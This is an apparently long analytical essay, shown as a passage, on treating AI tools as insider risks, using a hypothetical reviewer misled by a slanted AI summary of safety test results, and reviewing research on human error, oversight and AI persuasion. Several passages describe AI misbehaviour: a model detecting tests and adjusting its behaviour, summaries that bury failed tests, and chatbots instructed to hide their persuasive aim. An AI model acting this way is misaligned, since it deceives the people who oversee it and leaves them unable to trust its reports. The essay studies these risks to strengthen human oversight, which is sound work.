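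This was one unfinished case for an imaginary company, so it can't show how often real cases have the same gap. It supports Martin and Mercer's belief that the two fields can learn from each other, because guidance about people led to a question that the engineers had left out of their case. However, the reviewer's problem is broader than malign influence, because it could also come from a tool with an accidental slant.

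### Objections to treating a tool like an employee

Much of personnel security relies on motives that an AI tool doesn't have, such as a career to protect, a grievance against a manager or a fear of prison. Martin and Mercer accept that none of the usual checks on a job applicant applies directly to an AI system, and their substitutes are only loosely equivalent. For example, they substitute a model card for an applicant's references, but the card usually comes from the company that developed the model rather than from a former employer.

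Deterrence doesn't transfer to AI tools any better. Martin and Mercer apply it instead to outsiders, who might give up on tampering with an AI system if they expected the organisation to catch and expose them. That could discourage someone from planting a slant, but it can't prevent an accidental one, because nobody chose to introduce it.

The best reply is that testing can partly make up for the missing background checks. A company can easily give a tool the same decision five hundred times, changing one detail each time, which no employer can do with an applicant. This works well for finding a slant that is always present, but poorly for one that appears only on a chosen occasion. Barrett and colleagues also list as an open problem that a model might detect a test and adjust its behaviour.

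Monitoring an AI tool after adoption is also difficult. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, reports that companies have trouble establishing a baseline of normal behaviour for agents. For a tool that only advises, a baseline of computer activity would be little use anyway. The tool opens the same files and produces a page of text whether its summary is fair or slanted, so somebody has to examine the content to tell the difference.

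The evidence for this approach is also thin. Martin and Mercer call the evidence base on insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI, or "weak" in the journal version of their paper, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025). They acknowledge that many established personnel security practices rest on limited evidence, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs of a human insider. Their examples of AI insiders come mostly from experiments and demonstrations, and they cite no trial in which managing an AI system as an insider reduced harm.

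A sceptic might also ask what the word "insider" adds, since good software teams already test products before adoption and after updates. Thinking of a tool as an insider does remind a company to keep checking it after years of good service and to consider who might have tampered with it. But it also encourages people to look for betrayal, when the reviewer's tool may be an ordinary product with a mild tendency to reassure.

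Vetting could even make the reviewer less careful. A tool that buries one failure in two hundred would pass the 59-case test without a mistake about three times in four. The company would then approve it, and the reviewer would have an official reason not to open the original results.

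## The view that this is a problem of human error, not of security

A company could vet its summarising tool thoroughly and still give the reviewer only one afternoon to deal with thousands of pages of test results. People who study accidents would look first at that time limit. To them, the reviewer who approved the unsafe model made an ordinary mistake, and the company should change the conditions that made it likely. Looking for disloyalty would be pointless, because there is none to find, and it could discourage staff from admitting future mistakes.

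Much of this thinking comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) contrasts two ways of responding to accidents. In the "person approach", organizations blame carelessness or moral weakness and rely on discipline, retraining and extra procedures. In the "system approach", investigators expect even good people to make mistakes, and look for what made this one likely and why the safeguards didn't stop it. Reason accepts that blaming a person is emotionally satisfying and often suits managers and lawyers. But as the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) points out, it leaves the other causes in place, so the same error is likely to happen again. If the AI company replaced its reviewer, the new one would have the same tool and deadline.

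Some evidence suggests that front-line staff are rarely the main problem. Reason cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. An earlier paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), discusses an industry analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes, and only about 8% began with the plants' operators. Most of the others came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and designers. These figures are old and depend on how the analysts sorted the causes, but the AI company's choice of tool and deadline would clearly count as management decisions.

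Telling people to check more carefully may not help. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a court case involving AI-generated transcripts that appeared to carry a real transcriber's signature. The opposing lawyers found 39 discrepancies by obtaining an independent transcript and comparing the two, and Hopkins notes that nobody found the problem by rereading the same document more closely.

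### Errors and violations

Reason separates errors, which people don't intend, from violations, in which they knowingly break a rule. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* divides errors into slips and lapses, in which the action doesn't go as planned, and mistakes, in which the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams of a drug but writes 5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose has made a mistake.

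The release reviewer made a mistake in this sense. The remedy is better information, such as a summary that puts every failed test at the top, and training in how the tool goes wrong.

Violations have different causes. In a companion chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason says that people who violate a rule usually mean to break it but, unless they are terrorists or saboteurs, don't want the harm that sometimes follows. His example is the British railway workers who coupled wagons. The rules forbade standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But the coupling was sometimes too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only when the wagons met. Workers therefore stood between the wagons to connect them, and every year some of them died.

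Reason thinks that people break rules when the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks. He would rather make compliance more attractive than increase the penalties. That means writing workable procedures that describe the quickest way to do the job. He reports that investigators could trace nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry to bad procedures.

The distinction between errors and violations matters to the AI company because a careless response to errors could lead to violations. If the company orders reviewers to read all the original results but keeps the same deadline, they won't have time, and they will soon be signing that they have read pages they haven't opened. The next unsafe release will then look like misconduct, and the company will be able to blame the reviewers, even though its own rule made the violation almost inevitable.

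### Training crews to question the captain

Aviation has ways of checking trusted people without accusing them. One is crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question the captain and speak up about danger. It began after a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed in Portland in 1978, killing ten people. According to Rogers (2024), in *Learning from aviation….Clinician Resource Management*, investigators who studied the cockpit recordings concluded that the captain had failed to accept input from the crew and that the crew had not been assertive enough.

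Everyone receives the training, so taking part doesn't reflect on anyone's loyalty or competence. The US Navy teaches seven skills, including communication, assertiveness and decision making, and an instructor assesses every naval aviator once a year during a real or simulated flight. A co-pilot who asks the captain about the fuel is doing what the Navy has taught them both to do, so the captain has little reason to take offence.

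Researchers usually evaluate crew resource management training by asking whether people like it, what they learn, whether they behave differently and whether accidents become less common. The evidence is good on the first three but not on accidents. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (2008), which combined the results of earlier studies, found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. But *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 published accounts, noted that nobody had yet determined the training's true impact.

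O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, examined the Navy's version of this training using 51,570 survey responses, tests of knowledge and attitudes, and accident records from 1997 to 2007. Naval aviators thought the training was useful and generally knew its content, but evidence that it affected the accident rate was lacking. The Navy trains all its aviators, so the team had no untrained group for comparison and couldn't rule out a benefit. Two earlier studies of naval accident rates had produced conflicting results, and other research suggests that the improvement in attitudes fades over time. The evidence from hospitals has similar gaps. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, called for more robust studies and more precise measures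 of the results.

Even if the training works well in a cockpit, it may help the AI company less. The crew in Portland had fuel gauges, so they had something definite to tell the captain. The manager who gave the second signature had only the reviewer's summary, and an assertive manager with no other information would probably have signed too. The company could train managers to routinely ask whether the reviewer has looked at the original results, but that would help only if the manager could refuse to sign when the answer was no.

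### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that did not cause an accident. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The regulator also generally waives penalties for people who promptly report that they inadvertently broke a rule, as long as no crime or accident was involved.

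Reason argues that reporting depends on trust, and trust depends on a "just culture", in which everyone understands which actions deserve blame and which don't. This is a strong argument against sending the reviewer's case to an insider-threat program, because colleagues who saw an honest mistake lead to a security investigation would have good reason not to report their own.

It is harder to show that reporting prevents accidents. In his 1990 paper, Reason cites research comparing safe companies with unsafe ones that were otherwise similar. An effective safety information system was the second-best way to tell them apart, after senior managers' concern for safety. This is some support for reporting, but good management may produce both good information and few accidents, and the finding doesn't separate confidential reporting from other ways of gathering information.

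Collecting incidents makes patterns visible. British studies of trains that passed red signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases, which suggested that the main problem was hard-to-see or badly placed signals rather than careless drivers.

Reporting still misses errors that nobody notices. Aviation partly addresses this too, by having computers scan flight recordings for heavy landings, fast approaches and other departures from safe limits, whether or not the pilot noticed them. A program that checks each release for buried test failures would do the same for the AI company. This is monitoring, and it may collect much the same data as an insider-threat program. The main difference is that a safety team would treat a mismatch as information about the tool, which would be less likely to make staff feel spied on.

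### What human oversight needs in order to work

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has applied similar ideas to people who check automated decisions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is mainly about systems that decide things such as who receives a welfare benefit, but it also discusses tools that only make recommendations. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on such a tool to treat it as if it made the decisions itself. That advice would cover the AI company's summaries.

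The European Data Protection Supervisor rejects twelve common assumptions about technology, people and how they work together. Two of these are that automation leaves human judgement unaffected and that people with the authority to overrule a system will be able to do so. Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers between 2014 and 2019. Its advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

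A third assumption, that explanations help people catch errors, may not hold. An explanation may describe how a system handles routine cases without showing that the system is unreliable in an unusual one, and a coherent explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. The EDPS also warns against using human oversight to make up for a defective system. The faults may be too subtle even for well-trained staff to notice, and the company may test the system less thoroughly because it expects somebody to catch them.

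Lisanne Bainbridge identified a related problem in a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes at length. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check that the machine does it properly. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The release reviewer, who has no time to read all the results, is in much the same position.

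The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research:

- The system gives the person a way to intervene and, if necessary, overrule it.
- The person has the information needed to understand and evaluate its output.
- The person is free to overrule it when appropriate.
- The person's intentions fit the job, which includes wanting to prevent harm.

The reviewer could withhold approval and wanted to release only safe models, but didn't have the right information. Whether they were free to refuse depends on how the company treats people who delay a launch. A reviewer's good intentions also depend partly on the employer. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because management had set volume targets.

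The EDPS makes employers responsible for meeting these conditions. It says they should provide decent working conditions, enough time, a clear interface and training that includes examples of the system's failures. When something goes wrong, they should investigate the tools and procedures before blaming the person who missed the problem. Most support for this advice comes from individual cases and related research, and the EDPS itself says there is an urgent need for standard ways to measure whether oversight works.

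The EDPS discusses a proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. So the EDPS doesn't want organisations simply to trust their staff. The proposal includes rotating overseers and having several people make decisions together. A security manager would recognise both measures. Because they apply to everyone in the role, they don't require suspicion of anyone in particular.

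### What security scholars concede

Some security scholars accept part of this argument. In the ninth lesson of their guide, Bunn and Sagan say organisations should not assume that only consciously malicious insiders matter. They criticise the IAEA's 2008 definition for requiring malice, and warn that neither screening people for loyalty nor watching for links to terrorists will catch someone who simply has very poor judgement.

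Bunn and Sagan's main example is the anthrax letters of October 2001. Somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five died. Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence points to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, who died before he could stand trial. They say his main motive appears to have been reviving interest in the threat of anthrax, although he also stood to gain from a vaccine he had helped develop. They doubt that he meant to kill many people, because he could have killed far more.

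The Ivins case shows how much harm a person can do while believing, at least partly, that they are serving a good cause. But it is a poor example of an honest mistake. If Ivins did post the letters, he knew that they contained anthrax, and Bunn and Sagan admit that his errors of judgement were extreme enough to come close to the IAEA's idea of malice. In a less extreme example of theirs, the CIA director John Deutch handled highly sensitive classified information on an insecure computer connected to the internet, which Reason would probably call a violation.

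None of these people resembles a reviewer who follows the rules but acts on false information. The ninth lesson therefore supports the claim that loyalty checks are not enough, but it doesn't show that security staff should leave honest mistakes to somebody else. Bunn and Sagan want nuclear security managers to deal with unintended harm too. They suggest starting with a strong security culture and security measures that are convenient to follow, which is similar to Reason's advice on violations.

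They also think security can learn from how the nuclear industry handles safety. After a safety incident, a plant looks for the root cause and shares the lessons with other operators. In 2014 Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable in nuclear security.

### Faults that push everyone the same way

Reason's best-known idea compares an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move around, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, says that the holes open and close at random and that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action".

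The human-error view doesn't fit a slanted AI tool very well. Suppose reviewers at a large company make the wrong decision on 20 releases out of 200. If their errors are scattered, they might approve ten unsafe models and hold back ten safe ones, but if they all use a tool that plays down failures, nearly all 20 errors could be approvals of unsafe models. Shorter hours and a quieter office would reduce mistakes caused by tiredness, but a well-rested reviewer who reads a slanted summary may still approve an unsafe model. More time would help mainly if reviewers used it to open the original results.

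Safety engineers can fairly reply that they have always dealt with systematic errors as well as scattered ones. Reason writes that mishaps are "far from being random", because the same circumstances can lead different people into similar errors. He uses the term "latent conditions" for weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system, sometimes years before they contribute to an accident. A slanted tool is a latent condition, much like a badly placed railway signal. Once the company has found the slant, it can repair or replace the tool and has no need to investigate the reviewers. This reply is largely right when the slant is accidental.

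However, finding the slant may be harder than finding a bad signal. When a train passes a red light, something has plainly gone wrong. Helmreich (2000) notes in *On error management* that aircraft accidents are highly visible and lead to exhaustive investigations. A poor judgement about whether a safety test matters may cause an accident only years later, or never, and people may still disagree about whether it was wrong. Without a reliable list of bad decisions, a safety team can't notice when they cluster.

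The reply is weaker still if somebody planted the slant. A person who has tampered with a tool can change what it does after the company fixes the first fault, whereas a badly placed signal stays where it is while inspectors look for it. The tool's past errors are therefore a poor guide to its next one. Publishing detailed lessons after an accident makes other operators safer, but after tampering it could show the attacker what the company had detected. Bunn and Sagan want nuclear operators to share more about security incidents, but only as far as "necessary secrecy" allows.

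A blame-free investigation could also miss the person responsible. If the safety team assumes the slant was an accident, it may reinstall the tool and erase the evidence of who altered it. The company can treat the reviewer as blameless and still ask who had access to the tool, but someone with security training needs to preserve the tool's records before anyone repairs it.

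## How far AI advice changes the decisions of trained people

All three views assume that a slanted summary can change what a careful, trained reviewer decides. The AI company could keep its release process much as it is if reviewers usually spotted and rejected bad advice, but their signatures would add little to the tool's output if they nearly always followed it. Recent experiments suggest that bad advice often changes trained people's decisions, though the size of the effect varies greatly with the task, and that the same people also reject some good advice.

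### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine has the clearest evidence, because researchers can use cases with known diagnoses and deliberately corrupt some of the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run this way in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference materials and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered advice, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

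Assessors who didn't know which physicians had received the errors scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Physicians given unaltered AI advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with errors. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

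Those averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors didn't lower scores on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the tool, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

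| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and nearly a third were wrong, which would be a high error rate for a commercial product. These figures therefore don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes in a hospital.

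*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations didn't remove the effect.

In these studies the researchers planted the errors, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied mistakes that a tool made by itself. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. Physicians first answered alone, then saw the tool's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

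The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the tool kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to agree with the tool may have read its sources generously. Still, the result is a warning for the AI company, whose reviewer may trust a summary more because it cites page 900 of the test results, even if that page doesn't support the summary.

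### Experts who ignore good advice

The dermatologists also made the opposite mistake of not following correct advice. They still finished with a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they began with a wrong answer and the tool had the right one.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which a language model did little to improve physicians' scores. Researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases, with or without the model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Some physicians may have rejected its good advice, and others may have asked it unhelpful questions.

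Later results are more encouraging. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports that diagnosis improved among 70 clinicians whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI help. In the first period, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with the AI. Accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

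That harm rate is reassuring about the pathology tool but less informative about the pathologists. People using a tool that is seldom wrong have few chances to follow it into error, so a low harm rate doesn't show that they would resist a slanted tool. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) offers more direct evidence of resistance. In it, physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI erred. Those who did were influenced mainly by advice that came early and with little help in interpreting it.

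Evidence from a working clinic also suggests that physicians keep some independence from AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The physicians were therefore probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The trial did not test how they would have responded to deliberately wrong assessments.

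Judges seem harder to influence than doctors. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on risk assessments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates were about the same as those of judges who had no recommendations. Several studies found that judges often overrode the recommendations, and one found that the advice influenced judges less over time. The review concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance.

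A judge can weigh a risk score against the rest of the file, which the judge can read independently. The release reviewer knows little about the test results beyond the summary, and so has much less to check the summary against.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 future army officers, all cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than a demographically similar group of 702 members of the public in nine countries. West Point teaches cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, which may explain the difference. But the academy also selects its students, and only 45% of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey, so the experiment can't isolate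 the effect of training.

Kahn and colleagues also describe a crew that distrusted a machine that was right. They write that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. The AI company has a similar reason not to teach its reviewers to distrust every summary, because a reviewer who dismisses an accurate report of a failed test could approve an unsafe model.

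### Slanted tools and open judgements

Researchers can't score open judgements as right or wrong, but they can measure whether people move towards a tool's slant.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

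*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. The 2,582 participants were ordinary internet users, not specialists. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured the tests (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

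People who wrote with the assistant finished nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information alone can't explain the change. The experiments didn't establish the cause. People may come to believe what they have written, or the suggestions may make one side's arguments easier to remember.

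In the second experiment, the team measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who saw the assistant's slanted suggestions again moved towards the position it favoured, while the comparison group's did not. Most of those who saw the suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. The team measured only the short-term effect.

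This matters to the AI company if its reviewer uses an assistant to draft the reasons for a release. The reviewer may think of the assistant as just a faster way to type, and sincerely tell an investigator that it played no part in the decision.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to an official's work. The researchers asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The researchers had randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them.

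People moved towards the chatbot's politics even when those politics conflicted with their own. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised the share for education by 5.0 points (2.6 to 7.4) and cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points (3.9 to 9.3). Discussions averaged only about five exchanges.

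About 54% of participants who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but they seemed to shift as much as those who didn't. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from noticing. It also measured budgets only immediately after the conversation, so it can't show whether the change would last.

The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in which considerations they emphasised. The conservative version, for example, talked more about security and the sacrifices of veterans. A release summary could be slanted in the same way without any false sentences, by dwelling on customers' needs and mentioning the failed intrusion test only briefly.

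### AI persuasion compared with paid experts

People have always had to weigh one-sided advice, some of it from skilled advocates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI is more persuasive than human advocates. In the first three of their four experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

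In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points on average, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. They were more persuasive than every group of people, some of whom had prepared thoroughly and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
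| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

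The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Accuracy mattered much less, as true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. A reviewer who asks an AI tool to justify its recommendation could likewise receive dozens of reasons and have no time to check them.

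In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

These results may overstate the danger to the reviewer. The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas a summarising tool usually has no such instruction. The people it persuaded were also volunteers with no professional duty to get the answer right. Among people who knew more about the issue, the AI still led human persuaders, but by 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

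### Whether warnings and expertise protect people

General warnings seem to do little. In the second writing experiment, Williams-Ceci's team told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions.

Labeling the source as AI was equally ineffective in an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no useful information.

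A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side to argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points, so knowing the tool's purpose halved its influence but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately chosen issues on which people were relatively easy to persuade. They suggest the benefit might fade as people get used to such notices.

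*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a smaller benefit from a different warning. In the experiment, 2,144 people in the United States talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning that the model was biased against the person's own political party reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Those who read this warning argued back more. A vaguer message, that models have biases their developers try to correct, was less effective.

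In this case the warning did harm, because ChatGPT was giving truthful information that most economists accept, and the warned participants kept more of their misconceptions. The AI company could have the same problem if it told reviewers that its tool was biased towards approving a release, because they might then discount a sound argument that a failed test was unimportant.

A warning about a particular answer is more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the Pakistani trial, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating, which the researchers had derived from three other language models.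 These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general score. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may well detect a wrong diagnosis, but if they share the first model's bias on a question with no settled answer, the light would be green despite the bias.

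Expertise usually helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not enough to rely on. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. Some of these people would have been wrong without any AI, so the figures don't measure its influence alone. When the AI explained its reasoning in text, the two groups did not differ significantly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 trainee doctors, found that further training in radiology gave strong protection, but this needs to be confirmed in larger studies.

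There is weaker evidence that knowing about AI makes people less easily swayed by its advice than that knowing the subject does. Some of the Democrats in Fisher and colleagues' study who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less towards the chatbot's position, but the pattern was inconsistent. All the Pakistani physicians had taken a course on AI, and the AI's errors still misled many of them. That trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced their effect.

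### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, while the release reviewer might use the same tool every day for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. When they contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

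That decay would help voters, who have time to reconsider before an election. It would help the reviewer much less, because a release decision happens once and a customer may already be using the unsafe model by the time the reviewer's confidence in it fades.

Repeated use could also strengthen the effect. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly classified faces as more sad or more happy while working with a biased AI they believed was a person. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first round to 55.3% in the last. The judges, by contrast, paid less attention to recommendations over time. Months of use might teach a reviewer where the tool goes wrong, or the reviewer might lose the habit of checking.

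A tool's reliability probably affects which of these happens. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the trials with AI-trained physicians, half of the recommendations in the affected groups were wrong, so an alert physician had good reason to become suspicious. A reviewer whose summaries mislead once in two hundred releases has almost no reason to. The experiments may therefore overestimate how often bad advice does harm, but underestimate how likely a reviewer is to follow bad advice when it appears.

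The participants also faced few consequences for mistakes. A physician who misdiagnoses a hypothetical patient doesn't have to explain the error to a family or a medical board. Personal accountability might make people check more carefully, and there is some evidence that it makes them rely on AI less. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed AI recommendations less often when their reliance was public. But they could have been rejecting good advice to look competent, so a company that publicly tracks how often its reviewers agree with the tool may not get better decisions.

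High stakes could also make AI advice either more or less influential. A reviewer might read more closely before approving a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers, but the most important releases may also have the tightest deadlines. Researchers can't ethically plant errors in decisions like these without a safeguard against harm. None of the experiments described here tested auditors, intelligence analysts or people who approve AI models, so applying the figures to them involves some guesswork. The budget exercise most resembles their work, but its participants were pretending to be mayors and the money was imaginary.

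## What insider-threat monitoring can and cannot detect

Most people in the second writing experiment denied that a slanted assistant had influenced them, so an organisation can't rely on its staff to notice and report the problem. Insider-threat programs instead collect records of what people do and search them for signs of trouble. This finds some malicious insiders, although less reliably than some published figures suggest. It is a poor way to find one honest employee whose judgement an AI tool has shifted, but similar records can reveal a shift across a whole group.

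### From a first signal to an inquiry

The US government has published its model for insider-threat programs in detail. President Obama issued Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, and a national policy and minimum standards followed in November 2012. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) collects these texts.

Agencies start by warning their staff. Everyone with a clearance signs an agreement that the agency may monitor their computer activity and use what it finds against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Agencies repeat the warning in a banner on the network. Staff receive training within 30 days of starting, and every year after that, on how adversaries recruit insiders, what behaviour should cause concern and how to report it.

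Insider-threat programs can draw on many sources. Software on classified networks logs activity and flags suspicious behaviour, and colleagues can report concerns electronically. The security office supplies polygraph reports, travel records and financial disclosures. IT staff supply print logs and records of unauthorised USB drives, and human resources supplies payroll and disciplinary files.

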